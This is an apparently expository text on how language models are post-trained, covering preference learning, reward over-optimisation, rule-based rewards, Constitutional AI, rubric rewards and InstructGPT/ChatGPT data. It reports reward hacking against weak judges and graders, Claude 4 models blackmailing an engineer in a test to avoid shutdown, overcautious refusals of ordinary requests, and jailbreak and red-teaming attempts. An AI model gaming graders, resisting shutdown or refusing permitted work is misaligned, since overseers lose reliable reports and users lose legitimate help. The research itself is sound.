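Here $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the answer $y$ has changed since this training began. At the start, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the predicted preference rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. The update is strongest for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

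DPO removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning loop and the need to sample answers during training. It still needs comparisons, a copy of the starting model and the Bradley–Terry formula. In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat RLHF with PPO at summarising and answering single questions. But DPO in this form learns only from a fixed set of answers, whereas a reward model can also score the new kinds of answer that an assistant starts to write as training changes it.

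### Two founding experiments

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed how much comparisons could add to demonstrations in summarization. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to reproduce the short summaries that users of the forum site Reddit had added to their own posts. They then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to them and ran PPO against it. The resulting model had 1.3 billion parameters, and judges preferred its summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that was trained only on demonstrations.

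The new summaries were also longer, and judges may have preferred them partly for that reason. After a correction for length, the rate at which judges preferred the summaries of a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model fell by about five points to roughly 65 per cent, so length explains only part of the gain. The reward model had also learned more than length. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, it scored the original above the altered version 97 per cent of the time. The RLHF models also summarised news articles well, although they had been trained only on Reddit posts.

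The experiment did not settle whether comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations. The comparisons took thousands of hours of work, and Stiennon and colleagues could not also collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written summaries to test against them.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues applied the method to open conversation and collected separate data for two goals. For helpfulness, crowd workers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The data came in three batches, as better models became available to talk to:

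| Model that the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A 52-billion-parameter model trained to act as if prompted with sample conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, with an early reward model picking the best of several replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

The two goals conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a refusal tends to win the comparison when the request is dangerous and lose it when the request is ordinary. Reward models trained on both kinds learned to distinguish the two situations, and larger ones did so more easily. Bai and colleagues regretted continuing each conversation from the more harmful reply, because the harmlessness data then followed exchanges as they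 got worse and contained little about how to steer them back.

Workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, although Bai and colleagues caution that this may not hold for real tasks. RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores on standard language tests, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples.

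The comparisons did less to encourage honesty. The instructions told workers that lying isn't helpful, but few workers checked facts, and workers often chose replies with broken web links. In one test, which used a question about American presidential elections, the reward model scored a fluent explanation with several errors much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

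Both teams found that a model can learn to score higher without getting better. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and ran RLHF against only one of them. The two reward models gave the assistant similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to judge summaries from models trained to different degrees against an early reward model. With more training, the summaries improved at first, then got worse, until a higher score predicted a worse summary. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

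*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of answers changes as they are optimised further against a reward model. Collecting thousands of human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against the small models and recorded the gold model's scores at each stage.

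They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the assistant unchanged, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score followed a slightly different curve in each case:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how strongly the answers have been optimised. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the penalty above, describes how quickly that gain erodes. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at one point when $d = 2$, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 raises $d$ to 3 and reduces the gain to 0.75, even though the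 small reward model would give the winner a higher score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. In these experiments, the widely used KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It worked like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

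The likely cause is that a reward model learns from a limited range of answers. If longer answers usually win within that range, it may score length highly in general, even where extra words no longer help. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about detail and a polite tone, which a reward model can score highly even when they are irrelevant. A common remedy is to collect new comparisons of the assistant's latest answers and refit the reward model, as Anthropic did each week.

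Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO and similar methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning.

More data delays the decline, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before. Their theory implies that the distance developers let an assistant move from its starting point should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Neither this experiment nor Gao's used human judges,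 so both leave out the further gap between what labellers choose and what is good.

### Can one number stand for a preference?

A reward model gives every answer one score. The idea comes from economics, where von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility scale can represent a person's choices if those choices satisfy a few axioms. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that people's judgments of answers satisfy essentially none of these axioms. People's preferences drift while they label and depend on how a question is framed. They also combine honesty, tone, length and taste, which a single score cannot separate.

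Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. If people choose answer A over B 70 per cent of the time, and B over C 70 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that they will choose A over C 84 per cent of the time. But people may choose C, perhaps because A and B differ mainly in clarity while A and C differ mainly in warmth. Scores can also hide disagreement between people. If half the labellers want short answers and half want detailed ones, the two kinds get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared about length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of pairs can't reveal such groups, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

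A recorded choice may not express a preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. The person may prefer Lisbon, or may find the two cities impossible to rank and pick one arbitrarily, and the record is the same either way. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant because people construct them from reasons and values as the situation requires. They propose that the people affected agree on standards for what a good assistant does, and that learned rewards be kept for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale.

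A score can be useful in practice without being a theory of human values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry formula a "local approximation" to a complicated process of feedback. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that even when the formula's assumption fails, training still finds, given enough data, the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed choices, with the most weight on the pairs that labellers saw most often. Ouyang and colleagues also found evidence that the scores capture something people share. They trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they had trained on.

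The score that best fits people's choices can still be a poor guide to their considered judgment. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that it can reverse the order people would give after careful thought, if they attend closely to some differences and skim over others. For example, people who habitually choose familiar formats do so consistently, so a single score fits their choices well. The practical reply is therefore convincing for modest optimisation among answers like those people compared, but much weaker for answers far outside that range. It also does little to answer the proposal of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who object to the target and not to the quality of the fit.

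### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Developers still collect comparisons in much the same form. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces each comparison to a chosen and a rejected answer for training, even when the interface recorded a finer grade. Developers try to collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, because each model's answers have their own patterns and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text it was trained on. A data supplier therefore typically delivers comparisons in weekly batches, and the developer refines the instructions as the batches arrive.

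Some comparisons now come from users. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, though developers might use these choices only to test models, not to train them. Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models, began selling this kind of testing to companies, and its annualised revenue reached roughly $100 million within about eight months.

Developers of the leading models do not disclose how much human preference data they use. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all its human comparisons and a full account of how its developers collected them. Many teams use judgments from AI models instead of human ones. Lambert says human work has shifted towards writing prompts and very difficult tasks.

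Developers can also build pairs without asking people to compare answers. For a maths problem, they pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "Respond in all lowercase", they give a model the same request, such as describing the ocean, once with the instruction and once without it. The answer that follows the instruction becomes the chosen answer, and a short program can confirm that it contains no capital letters.

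## How can written rules and automatic checks supply the signal?

Most of what developers want from an assistant is less exact than a ban on capital letters. They write rules such as "refuse politely, without a lecture" and have a language model judge whether each answer follows them.

### GPT-4's rule-based reward models

After RLHF, GPT-4 still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, and it also refused innocent requests or hedged too much. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* explains that such behaviour can arise when the instructions to labellers are underspecified. If the instructions don't describe a good refusal, one labeller may prefer a short apology and another a long warning, and the reward model learns some blend of the two. In one of the report's examples, an early version of GPT-4 declined to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, grouping cigarettes with illegal and harmful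 products.

OpenAI wrote more precise instructions and gave them to GPT-4 itself. A rule-based reward model, as OpenAI used the term, is GPT-4 acting as a classifier, with no training examples for that particular job. It receives the assistant's answer, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the user's prompt. The rubric can take the form of a multiple-choice question, with four options for the answer:

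- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, for example evasive or rambling
- disallowed content
- a safe answer that does not refuse

The reward for each option depends on the prompt. OpenAI gathered prompts that ask for harmful content and rewarded GPT-4 for refusing them. It also gathered prompts it knew to be safe and answerable, and rewarded GPT-4 for not refusing those. Without the safe prompts, a model could get the maximum reward by refusing everything. OpenAI added these rewards to the usual RLHF signal and wrote extra demonstrations for the areas it wanted to improve.

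Some rules need knowledge that ordinary labellers lack. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to attack GPT-4 with difficult prompts. One prompt described, in layman's terms, a way to make a dangerous chemical in a home kitchen, and an early version of the model supplied the steps. OpenAI collected more data on such requests, and the released version refused.

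GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5 did. It followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, 29 per cent more often. On a public set of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73 per cent of the time, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. These figures compare two different models and reflect all of OpenAI's safety measures at once, so they can't show how much the rule-based rewards contributed. Users could still get around the training with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass it.

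OpenAI later broke the rubric into smaller questions, which leave the grader less to interpret than "a refusal in the desired style" does. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), each question is a proposition about the answer that is either true or false, such as "the completion contains a statement of inability to comply". A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then rank combinations of propositions as ideal, less good or unacceptable, depending on whether the prompt calls for a hard refusal, a softer refusal or compliance. The system used 20 features to score hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

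### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's first assistants had a similar problem. Crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistants often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable request, they could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced all human judgments of harm with those of a model applying about ten written principles, called a constitution, but kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

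The method has two phases, and the first produces demonstrations. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will usually comply with a harmful request. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The software then prompts the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and the model writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. When prompted to rewrite the reply accordingly, the model advises against the idea. The software can repeat this cycle several times, drawing a principle at random each time. It then pairs the original request with only the final revision and fine-tunes a pretrained model on these pairs.

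In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model then answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits one of the principles. Bai and colleagues combined these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. If developers change a principle, they can generate new comparisons without hiring anyone.

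Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human judgments of harm. But they were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the workers whose judgments trained the earlier assistants had rewarded evasion. Part of the gain may therefore come from a clearer idea of what a good refusal is, and better instructions to human labellers might also have provided that.

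A list of ten principles is also much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. But short principles are vague. The instruction to find anything "harmful" or "unethical" in a reply doesn't define either word, so the model relies on what it learned about them in pretraining. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they recommended that a wider group redevelop them.

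### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI, the finished assistant trains on revised answers and on scores, and the text of the principles never appears in its training data. It has to infer the rules from their effects. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a reasoning model the rules themselves. (A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, a long stretch of working, before it answers.)

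OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then placed the relevant section of its safety policy in the system message, above a prompt that tested that policy, and had the model respond. The model quoted and applied the policy in its chain of thought. A reward model that also had access to the policy filtered the responses. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the system message and fine-tuned the model on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. To reproduce that reasoning without the policy, the model had to learn what the policy contained. Reinforcement learning followed, with the same policy-aware reward model scoring the answers, so no person had to write or label a response.

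OpenAI illustrates the result with a request, written in a simple letter-substitution code, for a payment method that the police could not trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, applies its policy against helping people break the law, and identifies the encoding as an attempt to trick it. It then refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions that look dangerous. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not.

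*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the method has also been used for at least one openly released model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. DeepSeek used the older approach for R1 and trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts labelled as safe or unsafe.

### How behaviour documents become training data

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from the company, developers and users. It contains a few rules that nobody can override and many defaults that users can change. It also includes short examples of borderline cases, usually with a compliant and a non-compliant reply for each.

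OpenAI's Model Spec is written mainly for people, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that no single method turns it into training data. Following instructions, refusing, expressing uncertainty and having a personality often require different techniques. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the document. Training may lag behind a revision, can accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the document. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a small part of this is because the tests judge older models by more recent rules.

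In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. They trace the fault to a gap in the safety data, which was mostly ordinary chats without tool use.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 demonstrations of good behaviour in scenarios much like the test, which reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with a temporary instruction to think about ethics and openness, and deleted the instruction before training, much as OpenAI had done with its policy. The rate fell to about 3 per cent. The assistant behaved well in both sets of responses, but it explained why more often in the new one.

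The most efficient data looked quite different from the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The pipeline that produced this data had six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Generate a difficult situation for a user, such as having to arbitrate a copyright dispute over AI-made content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
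5. Generate a response under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Give Claude the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit.

Three million tokens of this data reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent. Matching that with scenarios similar to the test took 85 million tokens. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the review of the user's message, the rate was 2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, but without the final rewriting it was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no such training. The constitution evidently had most of its effect in that step, when a model compared a finished answer with the text.

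They also trained base models on the constitution more directly, by generating documents that discuss it and stories about AI characters who act on it. The model learned these by ordinary next-token prediction before it saw any chat data. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. When the team turned the documents into questions and answers, the model recalled the constitution less well.

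OpenAI tried something similar with much less success. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, it trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well, a second copy on documents about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. After further training on maths, code and other reasoning tasks, the three did not differ significantly on average in tests where they acted as agents. This doesn't flatly contradict the earlier result, because OpenAI's documents described AIs in general rather than its own model's intended character, and it deliberately left out any later safety training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can change what later examples teach. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values when they had first been trained on documents about different specifications.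 A project with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, used both documents and chats, and credits the chats with instilling the traits robustly. Documents may have little effect alone and work mainly in combination with good examples.

### Verifiable rewards

A model can misinterpret a written rule, so developers prefer an exact check where they can get one. A verifiable reward needs only a problem with its final answer or a set of tests. Nobody has to write out a solution, because the model produces its own attempts.

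The usual training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. RLHF also rewards answers that score better than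 expected for a prompt, and GRPO uses the group average as the expected score.

If all eight attempts are right, the average is 1 and no attempt differs from it, so every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight are wrong. There is no contrast between success and failure, and the problem teaches the model nothing in that round. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation also sets the size of the update:

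$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The group has $G$ attempts, of which $k$ are correct. $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average parameter changes that would make the correct and incorrect attempts, respectively, more probable. With eight attempts, $\sigma$ is 0.33 when one is correct, 0.43 when two are, and 0.5, its maximum, when four are.

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ attempts in a group succeed or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts, that chance is 10 per cent for a problem the model solves one time in four and 66 per cent for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would provide no training signal. A problem is therefore useful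 only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for the model in training, and successful training makes it too easy. Some developers discard the unanimous groups and sample more problems to replace them. Larger groups also help, but they take more computation. Eleven attempts capture 95 per cent of the available signal from a problem the model solves half the time, but a problem it solves one time in twenty needs 69.

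The calculation also gives a rare success a lot of weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a single correct attempt among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, even if the model reached the answer by luck. Liu and colleagues, who ran the tests of base models with and without templates, removed the division by $\sigma$, which reduces that advantage to 0.88. But in a simulation by Bay and Yearick, performance on the hardest problems improved with the division and stalled without it.

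A check on the final answer will pass a flawed argument that happens to reach the right result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds written criteria to penalise false steps in mathematical reasoning. It also reports that training on both checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than training on either alone.

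### Rubrics for work without a single right answer

A patient's question about chest pain has no final answer that a program could match. It does have features that a doctor would look for, and a rubric lists them. A model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or not, and a weighted average gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. In an invented example, a rubric for the chest pain question gives weight 1.0 to urging emergency care, 0.7 to asking about other symptoms, 0.3 to mentioning common harmless causes and 0.9 to avoiding false reassurance. An answer that does everything except ask about other symptoms scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. A verifiable reward is a rubric with only one criterion, which a program can test.

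The weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study at Scale AI, which sells training data such as rubrics. The team collected about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. OpenAI models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using sixteen attempts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

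In a separate comparison, the researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. For the models trained with rubrics, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall rating. This method worked better in the main tests than adding up fixed weights.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
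| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a rubric improved on the unguided rating by 8 points, and so did showing it a good answer. Using both improved on it by 12. Much of the value of the AI-written rubrics thus came from the reference answers behind them. A fixed list of general criteria, such as that the answer be concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what each question required.

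GPT-4o-mini also judged the trained models in the main tests, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well. A later Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), suggests this is a real danger. The researchers trained a similar model on medical and scientific prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They then had three leading models from different companies regrade the answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the model's newly earned rubric credits all three regraders rejected.

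With the weak judge, the share of rejected credits rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific prompts. The training judge's scores kept climbing while the regraders' scores levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not grow. Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, merely implied the required statement, or covered the right topic without making the right point. The weak judge made these errors about seven times as often as the strong one.

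Training with a stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Graders using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but graders without them preferred the model from before training. The answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, so an answer could score higher by covering more, and few criteria penalised added errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes the same weakness in HealthBench and subtracts points for length beyond 2,000 characters. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, and the correction lowers its score from 64.2 to 50.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were less than half as long, and its score rises from 55.6 to 57.0, which puts it ahead of GPT-5.1.

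Models can also raise their scores by praising their own answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this "self-certification" as a known bias of AI judges, along with a preference for long or flattering answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that judges gave high scores to answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. After 600 steps of one run, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2 per cent of prompts. The rubric scores then don't distinguish between those answers, just as GRPO has nothing to compare when all eight solutions to a maths problem are correct.

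Developers can watch for this by grading a sample of answers with a second, stronger judge from another model family, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 training steps. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. Under the weak judge, this measure stopped improving at about the same time as the regraders' scores, while the problem was not visible in the training judge's scores.

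### What a training environment contains

An agent takes many actions, so a checker has to examine their result as well as the agent's final message. Developers therefore build training environments, which usually have four parts: a starting state, tools, a task and a grader. For example, the starting state could be a copy of a company's accounts with 40 unpaid invoices, three of them duplicates. The tools would let the model search the accounts, read emails and make payments, and the task would be to pay every valid invoice. The grader would be a program that checks the accounts afterwards to confirm that 37 payments went out and no duplicate was paid. The software restores the starting state before each attempt, so it can compare eight attempts just as it compares eight solutions to a maths problem. If the result is a written report, the grader can be a model with a rubric.

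The details around a task matter even when the task doesn't need them. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied system messages and descriptions of tools to environments where a user makes a harmful request. The tools were of no use for the request, but training on a mixture that included these environments still reduced misconduct in the agent tests faster than training on the plain chats did.

The grader is the weak point here too, because it checks only what its designer thought of. If it counts payments but ignores the amounts, a model can pass by paying 37 invoices one penny each. OpenAI tests for this kind of behaviour with programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating, for example because they demand an impossibly short program or running time. Repeated training on a faulty grader can also teach a model to look for what earns high scores from graders in general.

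### Subjects with no check

Some disagreements about an answer come from differing values rather than a faulty grader. In one Model Spec example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply provides one, and the non-compliant reply first asks the user to justify the business ethically. A program can't establish which is right, and a rubric would only record its author's preference. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a field like maths, where success is objective, but that it can't determine which trade-offs to make between values. Even if a developer trains a model to follow the tobacco example very consistently, people who think the assistant should raise the ethics first will still object.

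## What data went into ChatGPT, GPT-4 and models that publish theirs?

Developers can combine demonstrations, comparisons, rules and automatic checks in any proportion, and the leading companies keep theirs secret. OpenAI published the exact size of each dataset behind InstructGPT in 2022, described ChatGPT's data without giving numbers later that year, and disclosed very little about GPT-4's in 2023. The fullest inventory for a more recent assistant comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that released the post-training data for its Olmo 3 models.

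### InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a screening test, in which applicants flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers checked how often the applicants' flags and rankings matched their own.

Customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so the labellers had to write the project's first prompts. They made up some tasks and based others on uses that customers had described when applying for access. They also wrote instructions with worked examples, such as a request to label the mood of a tweet, followed by several labelled tweets.

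OpenAI trained a first model on this data and released a test version in early 2021. Customers could try it on a web page called the Playground, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on their prompts. Most of the later prompts came from there. OpenAI took at most about 200 from each customer and filtered out personal information. The team ended up with three training sets:

| Training set | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added to each prompt |
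|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The number of demonstrations overstates the variety of tasks, because the team made several entries from one instruction by pairing it with different worked examples. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the labellers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Together they come to roughly 550,000 tokens, less text than *War and Peace*. The rankings produced far more training examples, between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

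Requests to write something new, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 46 per cent of the customers' prompts. Open questions made up 12 per cent, brainstorming 11 per cent and chat 8 per cent. About 96 per cent of the data was in English.

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best wording for that prompt, and the team used the version that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. Labellers even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, so a modest amount of post-training data had improved answers to these customers' requests more than a hundredfold increase in size had.

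Many of the judges had also produced the training data, so the model had been trained to suit their preferences in particular. To test for this effect, OpenAI hired other labellers who had produced none of the training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original group did. But the new labellers came from the same two suppliers, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as aligned to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers. Labellers who worked on the training data agreed with one another on 73 per cent of comparisons.

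The team also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the instruction data behind FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version 79 per cent. InstructGPT had the advantage of RLHF, but a version trained only on the roughly 13,000 demonstrations also did slightly better than both.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that public datasets favour tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 per cent of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 per cent. The second is that public datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users. The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, which gave an advantage to data collected from similar customers. But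 the model was meant to serve those customers, so the result is good evidence that relevant data can be much more useful than plentiful data.

### ChatGPT

In the November 2022 post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described the same three steps as for InstructGPT, applied to a newer model from its GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI mainly changed how it collected the data.

Labellers, whom OpenAI called AI trainers, wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. For example, a labeller might ask for a plant that grows in shade and answer, as the assistant, with lily of the valley. The labeller might then mention, as the user, a dog that eats everything in the garden, and withdraw the suggestion, as the assistant, because the plant is poisonous. A demonstration with one prompt and one answer cannot include such a correction. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into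 dialogue and mixed it with these conversations.

The labellers could consult replies suggested by a model while they wrote. OpenAI did not report how much of the suggested text the labellers kept, but some of ChatGPT's first demonstrations were probably partly synthetic.

The comparisons came from conversations too. Labellers chatted with the bot, and OpenAI picked one of the bot's messages at random and generated several alternatives for labellers to rank, so the reward model could learn what makes a good reply in the middle of a conversation. For InstructGPT, most comparisons had started from a customer's prompt in the Playground. OpenAI repeated the process several times for ChatGPT, so later rounds could compare answers from an improved model.

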